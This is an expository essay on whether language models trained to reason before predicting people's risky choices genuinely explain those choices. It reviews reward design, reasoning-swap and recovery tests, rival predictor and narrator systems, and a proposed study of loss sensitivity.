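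1. The model writes 12 responses to the same problem, each with its own reasoning and prediction.
2. A program compares each prediction with what people chose and gives the response a reward.
3. Training makes the responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The main part of the reward is:

reward = 1 − |predicted share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

If 71% of people chose B and the model predicted 60%, it earned 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. It earned nothing from this formula if its two percentages didn't add up to 100%. It could also earn 0.25 for giving exactly one prediction in the required format, and another 0.25 for writing at least 500 characters before the prediction. No part of the reward depended on whether the reasoning was true of the people who made the choices.

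The researchers also trained two copies of the model to predict the percentages directly, one by standard fine-tuning and one by the method used for Centaur. They tested all of them on 1,462 new problems:

| Model | Mean squared error | Typical size of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first, before training | 0.0694 | 26 percentage points |
| Reasons first, after training | 0.0148 | 12 points |
| Predicts directly, standard fine-tuning | 0.0144 | 12 points |
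| Predicts directly, Centaur's method | 0.0155 | 12 points |

The differences between the three trained models could be due to chance. The model can therefore write its reasoning first without losing accuracy, but it can also predict accurately without reasoning. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, did much worse with reasoning (0.0526) than without it (0.0162 and 0.0163). Zhu and colleagues think this was partly because the smaller model failed to calculate expected values in its reasoning.

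Predicting a percentage also doesn't establish how any one person decided. If 71% of people choose B, each of them might have a 71% chance of choosing it, or 71% might always choose it and the rest never. People might also reach the same choice by different rules. In the problem with $27 for sure, the gamble has an expected value of $31.70, so people who compare expected values will take it. People who use the priority heuristic will take it too, because the minimum gains differ by only $2 and the probabilities of those gains differ by 0.1. A trace that calculates expected values could therefore lead to the right prediction whichever rule people used.

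### Whether the reasoning became more convincing

Twenty volunteers, most of them graduate students or researchers, each compared ten pairs of traces with the final predictions removed. In each pair, the model had written one trace before training and the other after. The volunteers found the trained model's reasoning more reasonable in 61.5% of trials. With so few raters, the true figure could plausibly be between about 51% and 72%.

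This is modest evidence that training made the reasoning more persuasive, but not evidence that the reasoning was correct, because the volunteers had no more information than the model about how people had made the choices.

Persuasiveness and accuracy didn't improve together either. The researchers had another language model, GPT-4.1, rate the responses as an expert would. Its ratings rose slightly during the first of three passes through the training problems, levelled off, and fell a little near the end, but the trained model's predictions were most accurate late in the third pass.

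### Giving one model's reasoning to another

The most informative experiment tested whether the predictions depended on the text. The researchers removed the final prediction from each response and asked the other version of the model to complete the response.

| Model making the prediction | Error with its own reasoning | Error with the other's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0694 | 0.0212 |
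| After training | 0.0148 | 0.0695 |

Giving the untrained model the trained model's reasoning closed 88% of the gap between them, and the trained model lost its whole advantage when it was given the untrained model's reasoning. These reasoning traces clearly had a large effect on the models' answers, although many reasoning traces have little.

It is less clear which part of the text had the effect. The researchers removed only the formatted prediction at the end, and one of the five kinds of thought they found in the traces was "producing a final prediction". If a trace still contained a remark such as "about 70% of people will probably choose B", the other model could copy the number. Copying would explain why the trained model, when given the untrained model's reasoning, had almost the same error as the untrained model. The untrained model can't have copied the trained model's predictions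 perfectly, because its error would then have fallen to the trained model's 0.0148.

Researchers could repeat the swap after deleting every estimate and remark about which option most people prefer. They could also insert a wrong estimate and see whether the prediction agrees with it or with the rest of the reasoning. Finally, they could stop the trace after each sentence and ask for a prediction, as Das and Dube did with the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the prediction hardly changed until the sentence with the estimate, the earlier reasoning would have contributed little that another model could use.

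Even if the swap passed all these checks, it would only show what affects the model's predictions. The sentence "people dislike uncertainty" might lead a model to predict 65% instead of 50%, although people had chosen by comparing only the minimum gains.

For the same reason, we learn little about people by counting the ideas in the traces. Expected value and risk aversion each accounted for roughly a third of the thoughts, which Zhu and colleagues take as a reason to pay more attention to theories in which people choose rationally. But the model already calculated expected values and discussed attitudes to risk before training, so the counts may partly reflect that earlier behavior. The researchers also collected written reasoning from the two models trained to predict choices directly. Those models predicted choices about equally well, but the reasoning they wrote could differ.

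### Recovery tests with invented choices

Zhu and colleagues also trained the model on invented choices to check that its reasoning adapts to the data. These experiments also work as recovery tests, because the researchers knew the rule behind every choice.

| Rule behind the invented choices | Predictions after training | Reasoning after training |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the option with the higher expected value | Steadily more accurate | Expected value was the most common idea and risk aversion the second |
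| The percentages are random | Always 50% | Nonsense in several languages |
| More people choose the option with fewer possible outcomes | Off by about 3 percentage points on average | Complexity aversion rose from about 16th to about 6th most common |

The first test was easy to pass because the model already calculated expected values before any training. Yet risk aversion, which had no part in these choices, occasionally appeared in its reasoning.

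With random percentages, the best strategy is to predict 50% every time, so the reasoning doesn't affect the accuracy of the predictions and nothing keeps it sensible. The result is reassuring in one respect, because the method didn't produce a persuasive explanation of random data.

The third test is the most informative. Only complexity affected the imaginary people's choices, not the prizes or probabilities. When one option had a single outcome and the other had two, two thirds of them chose the simpler one. The model learned to predict this very well, and some of its traces included the correct idea that people avoid complicated options. But about five other ideas came up more often, so anyone who took the most frequent idea as the explanation would have been wrong.

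Zhu and colleagues suggest that the prompt caused this result, because it still described the task as explaining how humans choose between risky options. They may be right, but the main experiment's prompt described the task the same way, so it could have introduced the same familiar ideas into the reasoning about real people, where nobody knows the true rule.

How often an idea appears is also a crude measure of its importance. A trace might mention risk aversion in passing but base its prediction on the number of outcomes. Deleting the sentences about each idea in turn would show which ideas changed the prediction. A neutral prompt would show how many of the irrelevant ideas came from the instructions.

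### Weaker systems that could pass

In May 2026, Wang distinguished between predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining it. Wang credited this kind of study with the first two, and perhaps with suggesting hypotheses worth testing. Wang considered reasoning that helps a model predict stronger evidence than reasoning that only sounds good, but still not enough for an explanation, because weaker systems might predict just as well.

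| Rival system | How it works | Results it could match |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor alone | Predicts choices without giving reasons | The accuracy of the predictions |
| Predictor and narrator | One part predicts, and another writes reasons for the prediction | The accuracy and the volunteers' preference |
| Narrator who knows the outcome | Writes reasons after learning what people chose | The preference, and the swap if the reasons reveal the outcome |
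| Textbook narrator | Repeats well-known theories and experiments | The frequent mentions of risk aversion and expected value |
| Narrator trained to please judges | Writes whatever raters find most convincing | The preference |

The two models that Zhu and colleagues trained to predict directly are examples of the first rival, and they matched the accuracy. The researchers could build the second by giving an ordinary language model the predictions of one of those models and asking it for reasons. They would then give the untrained model the reasons without the predictions and measure its error. If the error fell to about 0.02 again, the swap wouldn't distinguish the trained model's reasoning from reasons written to fit a known prediction.

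More recent studies give further reasons for caution. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) concludes that language models and people decide by different mechanisms, and that agreement between their choices isn't enough to show a shared mechanism. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models with 843 Americans who had said how much they would support affordable housing near their homes. When the proposed site moved from two miles away to an eighth of a mile, homeowners' support fell 0.285 points more than renters' on a four-point scale. In the closest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, the difference was 0.242 points.

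Despite that close match, the model made large errors. It understated the difference between owners and renters among Republicans and exaggerated it among Independents. Its answers typically varied only about a tenth as much as those of real people in the same group. An explanation based on its overall accuracy would have left out much of the disagreement among the people it was meant to describe.

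Cai and colleagues also had three models explain themselves before answering, and between 20.6% and 35.3% of their answers differed from those they gave without explaining. Some would have differed anyway, because the models generated responses with some randomness. Asking each question twice without requesting reasons would show how many. If writing reasons does change the answers, those reasons can't describe how the models answer when they aren't asked to explain.

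### Designing a test of loss sensitivity

Wang outlines what a stronger study would need if the proposed explanation were loss sensitivity, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose a language model writes that most people refuse an even chance of winning $25 or losing $20 because losses count double for them. A decisive study would combine several of Wang's suggestions. The researchers would first publish a prediction, before collecting any data.

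The central experiment would add a third starting point to the earlier test of whether people give extra weight to losses. The researchers would randomly assign each person to start with $0, $20 or $45, and adjust the options so that everyone chooses between finishing with $20 for sure and an even chance of finishing with $45 or nothing.

| | Start with $0 | Start with $20 | Start with $45 |
|---|---|---|---|
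| Safe option | Gain $20 | No change | Lose $25 |
| Gamble | Gain $45 or nothing | Gain $25 or lose $20 | Lose nothing or lose $45 |
| **Only expected value matters** | Gamble | Gamble | Gamble |
| **People value final amounts by their square root** | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| **Losses count double** | Gamble | Safe | Gamble |
| **People value gains and losses by their square root, with no extra weight on losses** | Safe | Gamble | Gamble |

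Loss sensitivity predicts that fewer people will gamble in the middle group than in the first. The last row shows why all three groups are necessary. If people care less about each extra dollar the further they get from their starting point, moving that point will change their choices even if losses have no extra weight. But the share who gamble should then rise steadily from the first group to the third.

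People also have to regard the starting money as their own, or they may not feel that they are losing anything. To encourage this, the researchers could pay them in cash a few days earlier.

Even a correct prediction of the dip might come from a textbook, because language models have read about many experiments on losses. A better test is to predict which people will change their choices. In a first session, each person would choose between many gambles, some with losses, and the language model would use those choices to write an account of that person, including how heavily losses count. If the person otherwise takes money at face value, the rule for an even chance of a gain or a loss is:

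refuse if the weight on losses > gain ÷ loss

The threshold for the gamble in the middle group is 25 ÷ 20 = 1.25. A participant who gives losses a weight of 1.1 should accept the gamble, and one who gives them a weight of 2 should refuse, but a particular participant's weight can't be found in a textbook.

As a control, a model trained without reasoning predicts each person's choices in the first session, and an ordinary language model writes reasons for those predictions. A third model then reads either the original account or the control reasons, without seeing the earlier choices, and predicts what the person will do from the new starting point. The original accounts deserve more credit than the control reasons only if they lead to clearly better predictions. They should also lead to better predictions than accounts written about other participants.

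Gaze could provide further evidence if people who give losses more weight also look at them more. That assumption needs testing, because Pachur and colleagues found that the number of looks was a poor measure of weight. The researchers could ask some people to count losses double and others to count them once, then check whether they can tell the two groups apart from eye-tracking data. They should also separate early looks from the last one, which may only be an effect of the choice.

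Before recruiting anyone, the researchers should run the whole procedure on simulated people who give losses a weight of either 1 or 2. If the model's accounts mention loss aversion about as often for both, the study should stop there. Otherwise, several results could still count against the explanation:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The same share gamble in all three groups | The starting point doesn't matter, so loss sensitivity doesn't explain these choices, provided that people saw the money as their own |
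| The share who gamble rises steadily | People probably care less about each extra dollar, and losses may have no extra weight |
| Fewer people gamble in the middle group, but the accounts don't predict who | Loss sensitivity may be real, but the model hasn't identified it in individuals |
| The narrator's reasons predict as well as the accounts | The accounts deserve no more credit than the narrator |
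| Gaze is unrelated to the weight on losses, although the linking assumption passed its test | Losses may affect choices, but not by attracting more attention |

If the explanation survived all this, Wang would still limit the claim to choices like these, made by people like those in the study.

### Generated thoughts and spoken ones

A cheaper alternative might be to have a language model imitate a person thinking aloud. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, tested how lifelike such imitations are. They used 630 remarks that ten students had made while solving chemistry problems with tutoring software. They gave GPT-4.1 what a student had just said and had it write the next remark as a novice might.

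The generated remarks were longer and more coherent than the students'. After a student said only "Two atoms", GPT-4.1 reconstructed the problem and worked through it in several steps. On a scale of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, generated remarks scored an average of 0.16 against what students said next, or 0.19 when GPT-4.1 could also read the problem, the student's entries and the software's feedback. That extra information also made the generated remarks follow more smoothly from what came before, and so less like the students' in that respect.

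GPT-4.1 also overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36% of the steps right, but the model put their chance of getting a step right at 69% on average, and at 83% when it had the extra information. Its estimates hardly distinguished the steps that students got right from those they got wrong.

The study was small, used simple prompts and tested a model from 2025, so newer models or better instructions might improve the results. The low similarity scores are also hard to judge without knowing how similar two students' remarks about the same step would be. But the difference in coherence matters for research on decisions. When a person mutters "twenty-five, twenty-six, about the same", the remark is some evidence that they compared the minimum gains, whereas a model's complete argument about the same gamble includes steps that the person may never have taken.

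The length of the reasoning in Zhu and colleagues' study isn't evidence about people either. The trained model typically wrote 500 to 650 tokens, but training had given it extra reward for writing at least 500 characters before its prediction.

### Replies to the criticism

One reply is that explanations are mainly for communication, so a reason succeeds if it helps someone understand or challenge a decision. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this view. Participants judged whether a short text was written by a human or a language model, using a list of features to look for. With lists from three leading models, they were right only 51.3% of the time.

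The researchers used 21,263 of these judgements to train a simulator of human readers. They then rewarded a model, Qwen 3.6, for writing lists that would lead the simulated readers to the right answer. In a new experiment with real people, accuracy was 63.8% with these lists, at least 8 percentage points higher than with any alternative, including training the model to write explanations that people prefer.

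Shu and colleagues note that explanations can affect people's decisions without being fully faithful to the model's reasoning. Their result also weakens any practical argument based on what the volunteers preferred in Zhu and colleagues' study, since people don't necessarily prefer the explanations that help them most. Wang accepts that reasons can be useful in this way but distinguishes this from identifying why someone made a choice.

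Another reply is that people rationalise too, so it may seem unfair to hold language models to a higher standard. People defend choices they never made and overlook influences on their choices, such as the position of a pair of stockings. Wang replies that psychologists treat people's reports as data and study when they are accurate, rather than simply trusting them.

A person who explains her own choice took part in making it, whereas a language model that explains her choice is an observer. In the study by Morris and colleagues, even observers who had watched all of someone's choices reported that person's weights less accurately than the person did. A fair comparison would give a language model the same 100 choices and the same questions. If its answers were more accurate than the deciders' own, the argument from human fallibility would be much stronger.

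A more modest reply is that language models can already help explain decisions in limited settings, for example by suggesting mechanisms for researchers to test. Wang agrees, and DeepSeek-R1's suggestion about how people use expert ratings led to a better formal model. Zhu and colleagues doubt that their training method can produce entirely new theories. They think it mostly brings out ideas the model already contains, so a model that predated prospect theory probably wouldn't have discovered the theory this way.

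Their evidence comes from small models, and far more capable ones now exist. To test whether the limit still applies, researchers could simulate choices from a rule that no textbook describes, train a current model on those choices, and check whether the rule appears in its explanations.
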